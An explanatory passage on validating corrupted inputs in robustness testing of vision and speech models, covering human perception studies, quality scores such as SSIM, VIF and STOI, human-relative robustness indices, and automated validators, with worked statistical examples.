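The same method works for video. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that corrupts the sound and the picture together, using 15 types of corruption at five severity levels. In the rain condition, water drops cover the frames while a recording of hard rainfall plays over the original sound. At level 5, the added noises are as powerful as the original sound.

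Maharana and colleagues tested whether people could still identify what was happening in corrupted clips. They cite Geirhos (2017), *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, an earlier version of the photograph experiments, for the finding that people cope with noisy images much better than networks do. They recruited 30 volunteers, mostly aged 18 to 50, and picked 30 "challenging" clips by hand, all at severity 5. Volunteers chose among 20 plausible labels for each clip and took about 20 to 30 seconds, long enough to play a ten-second clip at least twice. They averaged about 89% accuracy.

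Guessing explains very little of this result. With 20 labels, a random guess is right 5% of the time, and the figure corrected for guessing is still 88%. The study is therefore good evidence that many clips remain recognisable even at the highest severity with both sound and picture corrupted. Some volunteers said they relied on whichever of the two was more useful in a given clip, so a label can stay valid for the whole clip even when the picture alone no longer supports it.

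The study is too small to show how many of the benchmark's clips are valid at level 5. If all 30 volunteers watched all 30 clips, there were 900 answers, and a Wilson interval that treated them as independent would run from 87% to 91%. But the answers cover only 30 of the 14,046 clips in that test set. If everybody recognised 27 of the clips and nobody recognised the other three, the evidence about the test set would be 27 successes out of 30, with an interval of about 74% to 97%, assuming a random sample. The researchers picked the clips by hand, which could bias the result either way, because they looked for difficult clips but may have passed over ones that seemed hopeless. With an average of two clips per corruption, the study is also too small to show which corruptions are too severe. Maharana and colleagues report only a general impression that digital noise was slightly harder and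 human-related disturbances, such as crowds, were very easy.

The volunteers' 89% is not directly comparable with the models' scores. CAV-MAE, the most accurate model on this test set at level 5, averaged 35.5%, but it had to choose among all 309 classes, while the volunteers chose from 20. It also scored only 65.5% on clean clips, and Maharana and colleagues report no human accuracy on clean clips. The gap of more than 50 points therefore combines the effect of corruption with the volunteers' easier task and any advantage people already had on clean video. Testing the model on the same 30 clips with the same 20 labels, and testing people on clean clips too, would separate these effects.

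### When the label needs an expert

Observers must be able to do the task on undamaged inputs. Students can tell a dog from a chair, but most people could not find a tumour even in a clean mammogram, so a tester would learn nothing about the effect of blur if they failed on a blurred one. Experts make mistakes too, so they also need to be tested on clean inputs for comparison.

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, had ten radiologists read the same 720 breast-screening exams. The researchers blurred the images with a filter that removes fine detail, at nine severity levels ranging from no blur to a scale of 4 millimetres on the breast. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a randomly drawn level, and said for each breast whether it contained a malignant lesion. This let the researchers compare readings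 of the same exam at different levels without any radiologist remembering a clearer version. They then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of the blur, accounting for differences in difficulty between exams and differences between radiologists.

Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts had a malignant lesion, so a reader who always answered "not malignant" would be right 95.7% of the time. Makino and colleagues therefore measured how well the answers separated malignant from non-malignant cases, rather than plain accuracy. They also compared the radiologists' performance on blurred images with their own performance on unblurred ones.

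The effect of the blur depended on the type of lesion. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that show up as white specks, and radiologists became worse at detecting them as the blur increased, until the effect levelled off at the strongest settings. The blur had almost no effect on how well radiologists detected soft tissue lesions, such as masses, but it did impair neural networks trained on sharp images. Networks trained on blurred images were not impaired in this way, which supports the view that the blurred images still contained enough information. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two lesion types, radiologists and networks appeared about equally robust.

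A blurred mammogram can thus remain valid for one diagnosis and become doubtful for another. The evidence for each type of lesion is limited. There were 26 malignant microcalcifications and 30 soft tissue cases, and ten readers spread over nine levels gave only about 30 answers per level for each type. If 24 out of 30 were correct, the Wilson interval would run from 63% to 90%, even before allowing for repeated readers and cases. The statistical model helps by combining information across cases and readers, but "almost no effect" could still be consistent with a moderate loss.

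*MedQ-Deg* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret medical images, uses experts to set its two severity levels rather than basing them on where models fail. Three board-certified radiologists looked at a continuous range of each corruption and marked the limit at which diagnostic features were still intact and the limit at which diagnosis was difficult but still feasible.

This method takes far less expert time than a full reading study, but it measures what radiologists believe they could diagnose. Someone who watches an image get worse already knows where the lesion is, and may still see it when a person new to the image would miss it. A limit set for a type of corruption may also leave a large mass visible but hide a few white specks. Other radiologists could test for both problems by diagnosing new images at the higher corruption level without seeing the originals.

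## Can a quality score stand in for human observers?

ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million corrupted images made from 50,000 photographs. Collecting five human answers for each corrupted image would take almost 19 million trials. Many researchers therefore calculate a quality score by comparing the corrupted image with its clean original, which they have because they corrupted the image themselves. People then need to label only a sample, to show which scores go with recognisable images. This works if images with the same score are about equally recognisable, which depends on what the score measures.

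### What the image scores compute

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images one small window at a time. Let m and m′ be the mean brightness of the original and corrupted windows, s² and s′² their variances, and c their covariance, which is high when both windows are light and dark in the same places. Then

SSIM = [(2mm′ + C₁)(2c + C₂)] / [(m² + m′² + C₁)(s² + s′² + C₂)]

The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score for the whole image is the average over its windows, and identical images score 1.

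Suppose a tester adds noise with a variance of 0.01 to a photograph of a frog on a smooth leaf, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and C₂ at its usual value of 0.0009. The noise leaves the mean and the covariance roughly unchanged. On the frog's mottled skin, which has a variance of 0.01, SSIM is 0.0209 / 0.0309, or about 0.68. On the leaf, which has a variance of 0.0001, SSIM is 0.0011 / 0.0111, or about 0.10. The photograph's score therefore depends heavily on how much smooth leaf it contains, even though people don't need the leaf to recognise the frog.

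LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers called features. LPIPS scales the lists to the same length and measures how far apart they are:

LPIPS = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (f − f′)‖²

Here f and f′ are the scaled features of the two images, and w holds a weight for each feature. Identical images score 0. The weights come from people's judgments of which of two distorted patches looks more like an original. Those people compared appearances and did not have to name an object, so LPIPS would not measure recognisability even if it fit their answers perfectly.

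Visual information fidelity, or VIF, estimates how much of the original's visual information a viewer can still extract. It separates the image into bands of coarser and finer detail. In each band it treats corruption as a weakening of the signal plus added noise, and treats the human visual system as a further source of noise. For a band with signal variance S, a remaining share of signal power k, corruption noise D and visual noise N, the ratio is

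VIF = log(1 + kS / (D + N)) / log(1 + S / N)

The full score sums the numerators and denominators of this fraction separately over all bands and positions, then divides the two totals. With S = 15 and N = 1, the denominator is log₂ 16 = 4. Adding noise of D = 4 while keeping the signal at full strength (k = 1) makes the numerator log₂ 4 = 2, so VIF is 0.5. Reducing the signal to a fifth of its power without adding noise gives the same numerator and the same score, so a grainy picture and a faded one can both get 0.5. Doubling the signal power gives 1.24, because higher contrast counts as an improvement in VIF.

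### Using human data to set a limit

None of these formulas includes the label, so a tester needs human answers to turn a score into a check on validity. Hu, Salay and colleagues developed a method for this in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). They wanted testable requirements for vision software in uses such as self-driving cars, based on the principle that if a change doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the software's.

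They measured each change as 1 − VIF and called the result visual change. It is 0 for an undamaged image and 1 when all the original visual information is gone. They also set it to 0 if VIF was above 1 or if a second score predicted that people wouldn't notice the change.

About 2,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". For each corruption, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and corrupted images, with five answers per image. They sorted the corrupted images by visual change and looked for the point where human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. That point is the limit on how much change a model must tolerate. To pass, the model must be at least as accurate on images within the limit as on the originals. A second requirement, which has its own limit, compares the model's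 answers before and after corruption and needs no true labels.

For the accuracy requirement, Hu and colleagues tested only four corruptions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small, low-resolution photographs.

| Corruption | Largest tolerated visual change, ImageNet | Largest tolerated visual change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
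| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not tested |

Whether a drop in human accuracy is statistically significant depends on the size of the experiment as well as on what people can see. Suppose people are right on 95% of the originals. With 100 answers at a given level of visual change, a one-sided test detects a drop only when accuracy falls to about 90%. With 1,000 answers, it detects one at about 94%. A smaller experiment therefore tends to set a higher limit on visual change, which makes the test harder for the software and lets in more invalid images. A tester could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a drop matters, such as five percentage points.

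None of the 13 models met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some failed narrowly. For example, ResNet-50 failed on cars, an easy two-way question, because its accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under Gaussian noise within the human limit.

### Averaging over the full range of damage

A limit divides images into those that count and those that don't. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, instead compared people and models at every degree of damage. They simplified visual change to

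v = max(0, 1 − VIF)

and averaged accuracy over the whole range from 0 to 1. If a(v) is the share of correct answers at visual change v, the average is the area under its curve:

R = ∫₀¹ a(v) dv

Shen and colleagues estimated it by applying randomly chosen corruption settings to photographs, calculating v for each result and grouping the images into 40 bins by v. They calculated the accuracy in each bin, fitted a smooth curve that never rises, and measured the area under it. Every part of the range of v therefore counts equally, however many images it contains. The ImageNet-C average instead depends on how much visual change its five preset levels happen to produce.

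The human answers cover 14 corruptions and come from 7,718 participants on Mechanical Turk. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, in the same forced-choice procedure that Geirhos and colleagues had used. The participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals, or about 16 answers per person. No individual therefore has much influence on the results, and the data describe an average viewer better than answers from a few students could.

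There are fewer answers for any particular degree of damage. Each corruption has 5,000 answers on average, or 125 per bin if they are spread evenly. If half of those 125 were correct, the Wilson interval would extend about nine percentage points either way. Fitting a curve reduces this uncertainty by combining evidence from neighbouring bins, but it can also hide a sudden drop in accuracy.

Nine of the 14 corruptions also occur in ImageNet-C. For these, Shen and colleagues counted how much of the range of visual change each test set covered, treating a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. (The published shares are multiples of 1/39, so the count seems to have used 39 bins.)

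| Corruption | Share of range covered by ImageNet-C | Share covered by Shen and colleagues' test set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

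A test can have high coverage without being valid, because covering the whole range means including images in which the object has disappeared. The location of the gaps therefore matters more than the amount of coverage. ImageNet-C has almost no images with Gaussian noise below a visual change of 0.5, where a fragile model might already fail. Such gaps can affect rankings. A network called SIN scored higher than its variant SIN_IN_IN on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but lower over the full range.

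For defocus blur, ImageNet-C has no images with a visual change above 0.8, while the human limit for recognising cars was 0.98, so even its strongest defocus blur should leave most cars recognisable. For brightness, Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's range went beyond the human limit, although most of the images are within it, with a visual change between 0.4 and 0.8. Dropping severity level 5 for every corruption, as Zaigrajew and colleagues did, would therefore discard many blurred images that people can probably still use, at least for a task as simple as recognising cars.

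### Measuring a model against people

Shen and colleagues' Human-Relative Model Robustness Index compares a model's curve with the human one. Let H be the area under the human curve. Let L be the human lead, which is the average amount by which people are more accurate than the model, counted as zero wherever the model is ahead. The index is

HMRI = 1 − L / H

If the human area is 0.70 and the human lead is 0.14, the index is 1 − 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.80. A model that is never ahead of people would have an area of 0.56. If it were also ahead in some places, by 0.05 averaged over the full range, its area would be 0.61 but its index would still be 0.80. A companion measure, the Model Robustness Superiority Index, is the model's lead divided by the model's area, which here is 0.05 / 0.61, or about 0.08.

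The index reduces the effect of invalid inputs without needing anyone to identify them. When corruption wipes out the object, human accuracy falls towards chance, so a model that fails on the same images adds almost nothing to the gap by which humans outperform it.

However, the index does not correct for guessing. With 16 equally common categories, subtracting the guessing rate of 0.0625 from both curves leaves the lead at 0.14 but lowers the human area to 0.6375, so the index falls only slightly, to 0.78. With two equally common categories, the guessing rate is 0.5, and the same correction would leave a human area of 0.20 and an index of 0.30. An index from a two-way task therefore can't be compared with one from a 16-way task.

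None of the 21 models tested matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gaps were largest on blur. A standard ResNet-50 had an index of 0.635 on median blur, 0.521 on frost and 0.569 on glass blur. After brief further training on corrupted versions of about 12,000 photographs, these rose to 0.828, 0.690 and 0.770. Under Gaussian noise, the best three models were more accurate than people once visual change passed 0.85, although people might have done better with longer viewing.

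Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and models is larger than earlier tests had shown. The direction of the gap is well supported, but its size depends on using VIF as the scale. For example, if people and a model both score 85% up to a visual change of 0.8, and beyond it people score 60% and the model 10%, the area under the human accuracy curve is 0.80, the human lead is 0.10 and the index is about 0.88. Another quality score might spread the same heavily damaged images over the upper half of its scale. With exactly the same answers, the human area would then be 0.725, the lead 0.25 and the index about 0.66.

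### Can one limit serve several corruptions or datasets?

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, people's limits ranged from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for defocus blur. The limits would be similar for every corruption if VIF tracked recognisability closely. A tester who applied the blur limit to colour jitter would accept many images on which human accuracy had already fallen.

Limits may transfer better between corruptions that look alike. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the human curves for four kinds of noise (shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform), or between those for five kinds of blur, though not motion blur. They suggest reusing human data within each family, which would save a lot of work. Their evidence is that the curves' 83% confidence intervals overlap. This makes a large difference within a family unlikely, but it doesn't show that the curves are the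 same, because intervals from a small sample are wide and overlap easily. Models still need to be tested on each corruption separately, since most did better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise.

Reusing a limit on a different dataset is riskier. The limit for JPEG compression was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose images look blurry before any corruption. VIF measures the share of the original image's information that survives, and half may be enough for a detailed photograph but not for a tiny one. Hu and colleagues re-estimated their ImageNet curves from random subsets of 60% of the images and got consistent results. They concluded that a limit can be reused for new images from the same dataset but not for a different dataset.

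### Damage in the wrong place

All three scores combine damage from across the whole picture, but the label may depend on a small part of it. In a street photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, for example, a speed-limit sign might occupy 50 by 50 pixels, or 0.25% of the area. Painting a grey square over the sign leaves almost every SSIM window unchanged, so the average stays above 0.99. Covering everything except the sign with strong noise could bring the average below 0.2. If the label is the speed limit, only the noisy picture is valid, even though its score is far worse.

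The same problem affects Tramèr and colleagues' altered digit, since the 20 changed pixels are under 3% of the image. It also affects Makino and colleagues' mammograms, because a single score cannot show that a blurred image is still usable for one type of lesion but doubtful for another. Scoring only a box around the object would help with the sign, but the tester would have to know where the evidence is. A few altered pixels inside the box could also still change one number into another.

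Geometric changes cause the opposite error, in which a harmless change gets a very low score. If a picture of narrow black and white stripes is shifted sideways by the width of one stripe, every black pixel lines up with a white one in the original. The covariance is then as negative as it can be and SSIM is close to −1, although the two pictures look the same to a person. VIF also compares matching locations, and its model of corruption allows only for weaker signals and added noise. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict their method to corruptions that change pixel values without moving the content. Testers need another score or human observers to check rotated, shifted or warped images.

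LPIPS may suit a wider range of changes because it compares learned features. Shen and colleagues nevertheless preferred VIF, whose mathematical definition makes clear which corruptions it suits. The corruptions that a learned score suits may depend on its training data in ways that are hard to predict.

Different scores can also rank the same images differently by damage. Becker and colleagues measured ImageNet-C's corruptions on the COCO photographs with both SSIM and LPIPS. The average loss of structural similarity (1 − SSIM) was 0.163 for the mildest fog and 0.067 for the strongest Gaussian noise, so the fog appeared more than twice as damaging. LPIPS reversed the order, with 0.206 for the fog and 0.664 for the noise. A tester's choice of score could therefore determine whether the foggy images or the noisy ones are discarded.

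The SSIM loss for Gaussian noise at its highest level implies a similarity of 0.933, which is surprisingly high given that *RobustSpring* tuned its noise to 0.2. The two benchmarks use different images and noise settings, but a gap this wide suggests that they may also calculate SSIM differently. A threshold copied from another paper is safe only if the tester also uses that paper's implementation of SSIM.

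### Predicting whether speech is intelligible

Speech engineers have used calculations in place of listeners for much longer. One of the first such measures came from AT&T's Bell Labs around 1920. A widely used modern one is short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which Taal, Hendriks and colleagues developed for judging noise-reduction software and described in *An Algorithm for Intelligibility Prediction of Time–Frequency Weighted Noisy Speech* (2011).

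STOI compares a clean recording with a degraded one. It first removes the silent stretches, then splits both recordings into 15 frequency bands and tracks how the strength of each band rises and falls over time. It cuts these tracks into overlapping segments of 384 milliseconds, long enough to capture the slow changes in loudness that matter for understanding speech. For each band and segment, with clean values xₙ and degraded values yₙ, it calculates the correlation

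d = Σ(xₙ − x̄)(yₙ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₙ − x̄)² × Σ(yₙ − ȳ)²]

and the final score is the average of d over all bands and segments. Before this step, STOI adjusts the degraded track for overall loudness, so that turning down the volume doesn't count as damage. It also limits how far any one moment can depart from the clean speech, because a sound that is already inaudible can't become less intelligible.

A STOI score should rise as people understand more words, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that listeners understand 70% of the words. A tester still needs a listening experiment to find out which score corresponds to acceptable word recognition.

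In three listening experiments, Taal and colleagues found that STOI generally correlated better with intelligibility than five other measures did. A measure can look better than it is when tested on data its developers worked with, and *An evaluation of intrusive instrumental intelligibility metrics* (2017) notes that STOI was developed using two of the listening datasets the paper considers.

A newer experiment tested STOI on Spanish, which was not used to develop it. López-Espejo and Jensen (2026), in *An Objective Intelligibility Metric Evaluation on Spanish Speech*, played five-word sentences to 26 native speakers, who picked each word from a list of ten or answered "do not know". The sentences had bus-station noise at one of ten levels or no noise, and were either left unprocessed or run through one of two noise-removal programs. Across the 33 combinations, STOI's correlation with the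 share of words recognised was 0.94, and its rank correlation, which depends only on order, was 0.95.

Much of that agreement comes from the wide range of noise levels. On unprocessed speech, STOI ranked all 11 conditions correctly, but the noise level alone would have given the same ranking, because word recognition rose steadily as the noise got weaker. A robustness tester who adds one kind of noise at several strengths may therefore learn little more from STOI than from the noise levels themselves.

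A harder test is to compare different kinds of processing at the same noise level. STOI ranked the three versions correctly at five of the ten noise levels, but in reverse order at the weakest noise level. One reversal is weak evidence, since a random ordering of three items is fully reversed one time in six, and the versions may have been almost equally intelligible in such mild noise. The failure of ESTOI, an extended version of STOI, is more worrying. One of the noise-removal programs made speech much harder to understand in strong noise, yet ESTOI generally predicted an improvement, except at the most extreme noise levels. That program generates new speech sound, and López-Espejo and Jensen suggest that some of it may not have been in the original speech.

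The type of noise also affects how well a score matches human listeners. *On Loss Functions for Supervised Monaural Time-Domain Speech Enhancement* (2019) reports an earlier finding that in strongly fluctuating noise, STOI's correlation with listening tests was only 0.47, while ESTOI's was above 0.90. Such noise is common in robustness tests, for example when a tester adds traffic sounds to a voice recording. Scores can also match listeners poorly on unusual recordings. In *French Listening Tests for the Assessment of Intelligibility, Quality, and Identity* (2025), which used speech picked up through the speaker's body, none of the intelligibility measures tested, including STOI, correlated with listeners' results above 0.57.

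Even where STOI predicts average word recognition well, the answer may depend on a single word. Suppose a three-second recording says "The patient is not feverish and slept well", and a car horn covers "not" for 0.3 seconds. About 26% of the 384-millisecond segments overlap with the horn. If all of those scored 0 and the rest scored 1, STOI would be 0.74. Listeners would recognise seven of the eight words, or 88%, but many would conclude that the patient has a fever.

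## Can a trained model screen out invalid inputs?

A quality score measures how much an image has changed, but it can't identify the object the image now shows. Some testers therefore use a **validator**, a program or model that automatically decides whether a corrupted input is valid. One common design uses a model of the training data and flags images that this model reconstructs badly or assigns a low probability. Another uses a second model to identify what the image shows, or to check whether the original answer is still correct.

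### Flagging unfamiliar images

A reconstruction-based validator usually contains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that the tester trains together on the same data as the classifier under test. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Because the list is too short to hold every pixel, the VAE learns to keep the features that training images share, so it rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately. The validator compares each test image with its reconstruction and rejects the image if the error is above a threshold.

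In an invented example, a validator uses a VAE trained on MNIST's white digits on black backgrounds. It rejects any image whose squared reconstruction error, summed over all pixels, exceeds 25. The error is normally about 10. A tester lightens the 600 background pixels around a 3 from 0 to 0.2. People can still read the digit, but if the VAE rebuilds it on a black background, the error grows by 600 × 0.2² = 24, to about 34, and the validator rejects the image. Another tester reshapes a 3 into a clean 5. The VAE was trained on thousands of 5s, so the error stays at about 10 and the validator accepts the image, even though it is still labeled 3.

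A density-based validator uses a model that gives each image x a probability density p(x), and rejects images with a low density. The original label doesn't appear in p(x) either, so the reshaped digit passes again. An image that has lost all its content may pass too. Take a toy model in which 784 pixel values vary independently around mid-grey (0), each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then

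log p(x) = constant − ½ Σ xᵢ²

A typical image from this model has a sum of squares near 784, while a uniform grey rectangle has a sum of 0. The rectangle's log density is therefore about 392 higher, so the validator accepts it. Rejecting unusually high densities as well as low ones would catch the rectangle, but it would still miss the wrong digit.

### Riccio and Tonella's comparison with people

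*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compared two VAE-based validators with human judgment. It counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. A 3 that had become a clear 5 was therefore valid, so the paper measured label preservation separately.

The two validators set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images and sets the threshold so that it would reject a chosen share of normal images, here 0.01%. DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) also needs a set of images that don't belong to the task, and uses the threshold that best separates them from the training data. For MNIST, the outside images were small pictures of clothes.

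Riccio and Tonella tested the validators on images from five programs that search for inputs a classifier gets wrong. DeepXplore changes the lighting or adds patches, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the numbers inside a generative model, which then draws a new image. DeepJanus converts a digit into editable curves, bends them and redraws the digit. Each program produced 100 misclassified images meant to show a 5 for MNIST and another 100 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). All except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified images meant to show pizza for ImageNet.

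On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 220 people judged images by naming the class shown or saying that there was none. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity. The table shows the results averaged over the programs.

| Dataset | People recognised some class | Share of those that kept the original label | SelfOracle agreed with people | DAIV agreed with people |
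|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% | 79% | 83% | 67% |
| SVHN | 81% | 38% | 76% | 70% |
| ImageNet | 88% | 93% | 87% | 87% |

Overall, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Acceptance is weak evidence that an image has kept its label. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, and people recognised a digit in 90% of them, but only 9% of those digits were still 5s. The classifier was right not to answer "five" for the other 91%.

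Both validators also rejected about two-thirds of DeepXplore's MNIST images, even though people could read most of them. DeepXplore often left the digits on backgrounds that were no longer fully black. On ImageNet, the validators accepted every image, including Sinvad pictures that people saw as an incoherent patchwork. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to the VAE learning enough basic features from such varied photographs to rebuild almost any image.

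These percentages do not show how often ordinary noise or blur makes an image's label invalid. Every image came from a search for misclassified inputs, which favours images whose class has changed, and the search started from only one class in each dataset. Dropping disagreements also removed about a quarter to a third of each program's house-number images, probably including many of the most ambiguous ones.

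Later studies relied more on human judgment. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) left out distribution-based validators because they don't check whether an image keeps its label, and recruited 364 people to judge the images instead. With the larger of two starting step sizes, a diffusion model (a generator that builds images by removing noise) produced 87 misclassified MNIST images. People agreed that 35 of these showed a digit, and only 12 kept the intended label. The same method produced 73 misclassified pizza images, of which 63 still showed pizza. A validity rate measured on one dataset therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

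### Why high agreement can mislead

Overall agreement is a poor measure of a validator when invalid inputs are rare. In an invented example, people labelled 1,000 corrupted images and found 30 of them invalid.

| | Valid according to people | Invalid according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 956 | 24 | 980 |
| Validator rejects | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

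The validator agrees with people on 96.2% of the 1,000 images, but it catches only 6 of the 30 invalid ones. A program that accepted every image would agree with them on 97%. Most of the images the validator rejects are valid, and screening lowers the share of invalid images in the test only from 3% to 2.4%.

Cohen's kappa shows the weakness by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. If the validator rejected 2% of images at random, it would agree with people on 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02 = 95.12% of them. The observed agreement is 96.2%, so kappa is (0.962 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512), or about 0.22, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

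Riccio and Tonella's own counts follow the same pattern. Their counts for SelfOracle add up to 914 images on which the two people agreed, including 95 that showed no recognisable class. SelfOracle agreed with the people on 81% of the 914, whereas accepting every image would have agreed with them on 90%. It correctly rejected 29 of the 95, all from DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, where it rejected 75 of the 76 images. People recognised a class in all 61 images it rejected from the other sets. DAIV correctly rejected 40 of the 95 but also rejected 216 recognisable images.

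### Learning from human verdicts

A validator can learn from people's decisions instead of from the training data alone. *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) does this with a validator aligned with human judgment. According to *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), this validator predicts whether an image is valid but does not address whether the expected answer has stayed the same.

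*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines a small classifier with human labelling. It calculates 13 scores for each pair of original and altered images, including SSIM, VIF and a VAE's reconstruction error. The classifier learns from labelled pairs which combinations of scores go with valid images. It then labels the pairs it is confident about, a person labels some of the rest, and the classifier is trained again. With the same amount of human labelling, this method was more accurate than using VIF or the VAE error alone.

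On Hu and colleagues' small car photographs, the program reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 48.8% of the pairs. Ghobari and colleagues took the human labels from the correct answers, so all the mistakes were among the 51.2% of pairs that the program decided, giving it an error rate of 4 / 51.2, or about 7.8%, on those pairs. The program is still useful at that rate, since 19.3% of all the pairs were invalid. On photographs of power-grid equipment, people had to label only 19.5% of the pairs for the same accuracy, and the program's error rate on the rest was about 5%.

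### Asking a second model for the answer

A tester can check label preservation more directly by giving the corrupted image to another classifier and accepting it only if the classifier returns the original label. For tasks without a fixed list of classes, the tester can use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together. Asking it either "What digit is this?" or "Is a digit visible?" can reveal an unreadable digit, but only the first question can also reveal a 3 that has become a 5. Testers use models in a similar way to check edited text, questions with supporting documents, and images altered by worst-case search.

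Duan and colleagues used such a judge to test models that match captions to photographs, check statements about pairs of images and answer questions about pictures. Their program alters the image by editing a compressed code for it, and alters the text by paraphrasing and swapping words. The judge, Llama-4-Maverick, receives the original input, its known answer and the altered input. Its verdict is that the expected answer is preserved, that the expected answer has changed, that the input is invalid, or that the case is uncertain. The tested model's output can't influence this verdict, because the judge receives the output only afterwards, in a separate call that checks whether the output is wrong.

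In the main experiment, the tested models gave 148,314 answers that didn't match the original ones. The judge confirmed 81.7% of these as failures. In 14.8% of cases, it found that the correct answer had changed, so treating every changed output as a failure would have counted many reasonable answers as errors.

Nine graduate students then labelled samples of the confirmed failures without knowing the judge's verdicts. They agreed that 88.8 to 94.6% were real, depending on the task and type of input. This is far better evidence of label preservation than a reconstruction error. But if 90% of all 121,235 confirmed failures were real, about 12,000 would be false.

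Giving the judge the original may also make it accept corrupted inputs too readily, just as people recognize a bird in a noisy picture more easily after seeing the clean one. The students followed the same two checks, so their labels might not reveal this problem.

In other comparisons with people, the results depended heavily on the choice of judge and how the tester asked the question. Most of these comparisons used AI-generated pictures rather than corrupted photographs.

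- In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), four vision-language models judged the same 2,400 generated images as human experts. Kappa ranged from 0.47 for the worst model to 0.81 for the best.
- *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports that its automatic evaluation agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 pass-or-fail questions. On 117 questions that depended on specific evidence in the image, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when the procedure tied its answer to that evidence.
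- *Failure-Informed Image Self-Augmentation for Multimodal Large Language Model Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a judge that was almost useless as a filter. It gave most images very high, similar scores whether or not they kept the information needed for the answer.

Corrupted photographs may be harder for a model to judge than generated images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions but more affected by noise, blur and snow. A model that agrees with people about clean pictures therefore may not agree with them about pictures corrupted at severity level 5.

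### When the validator shares the model's weaknesses

If snow causes errors in both the tested model and the validator, the validator may reject a readable snowy photograph as invalid. The test then excludes the tested model's mistake on that photograph. In the extreme case, where the tested model validates its own inputs and keeps only those it labels correctly, its accuracy is always 100%.

Suppose people can recognise all of 1,000 snowy photographs, and a model gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Its true accuracy is 80%. Two validators each wrongly reject 200 photographs:

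| Validator | Model's correct answers rejected | Model's errors rejected | Accuracy on the remaining 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the model's weakness | 40 | 160 | 95% |
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 160 | 40 | 80% |

Both validators agree with people on 80% of the photographs, yet the first adds 15 points to the model's score and the second adds none, so a tester can't tell them apart by their agreement with people. The tester has to compare, among images that people have judged valid, the validator's rejection rate for those the model got wrong with its rate for those the model got right. These rates are 80% and 5% for the first validator, and 20% and 20% for the second.

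*Failure-Informed Image Self-Augmentation for Multimodal Large Language Model Self-Improvement* replaces the unhelpful judge with a filter that comes close to the extreme case. The filter keeps an altered image if the model answers correctly in at least one of several attempts. This may be reasonable for selecting training images, but in a robustness test it would discard every image on which the model always fails. It would also keep some unreadable images, because a model guessing among four options has a 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

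The usual remedy is to use a validator from a different model family. Duan and colleagues chose a judge unrelated to any of the tested models, and an image filter whose vision encoder (the part that processes the picture) was not used in any of them. *VRIQ* (2026) added a judge from a second family because its first judge, GPT-5.2, had also drafted the reference descriptions used in the evaluation.

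*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that model families fail under corruption in distinct ways, so screening with a model from a different family should remove some shared errors. It probably won't remove all of them, because noise, blur and snow cause problems for several kinds of vision-language model.

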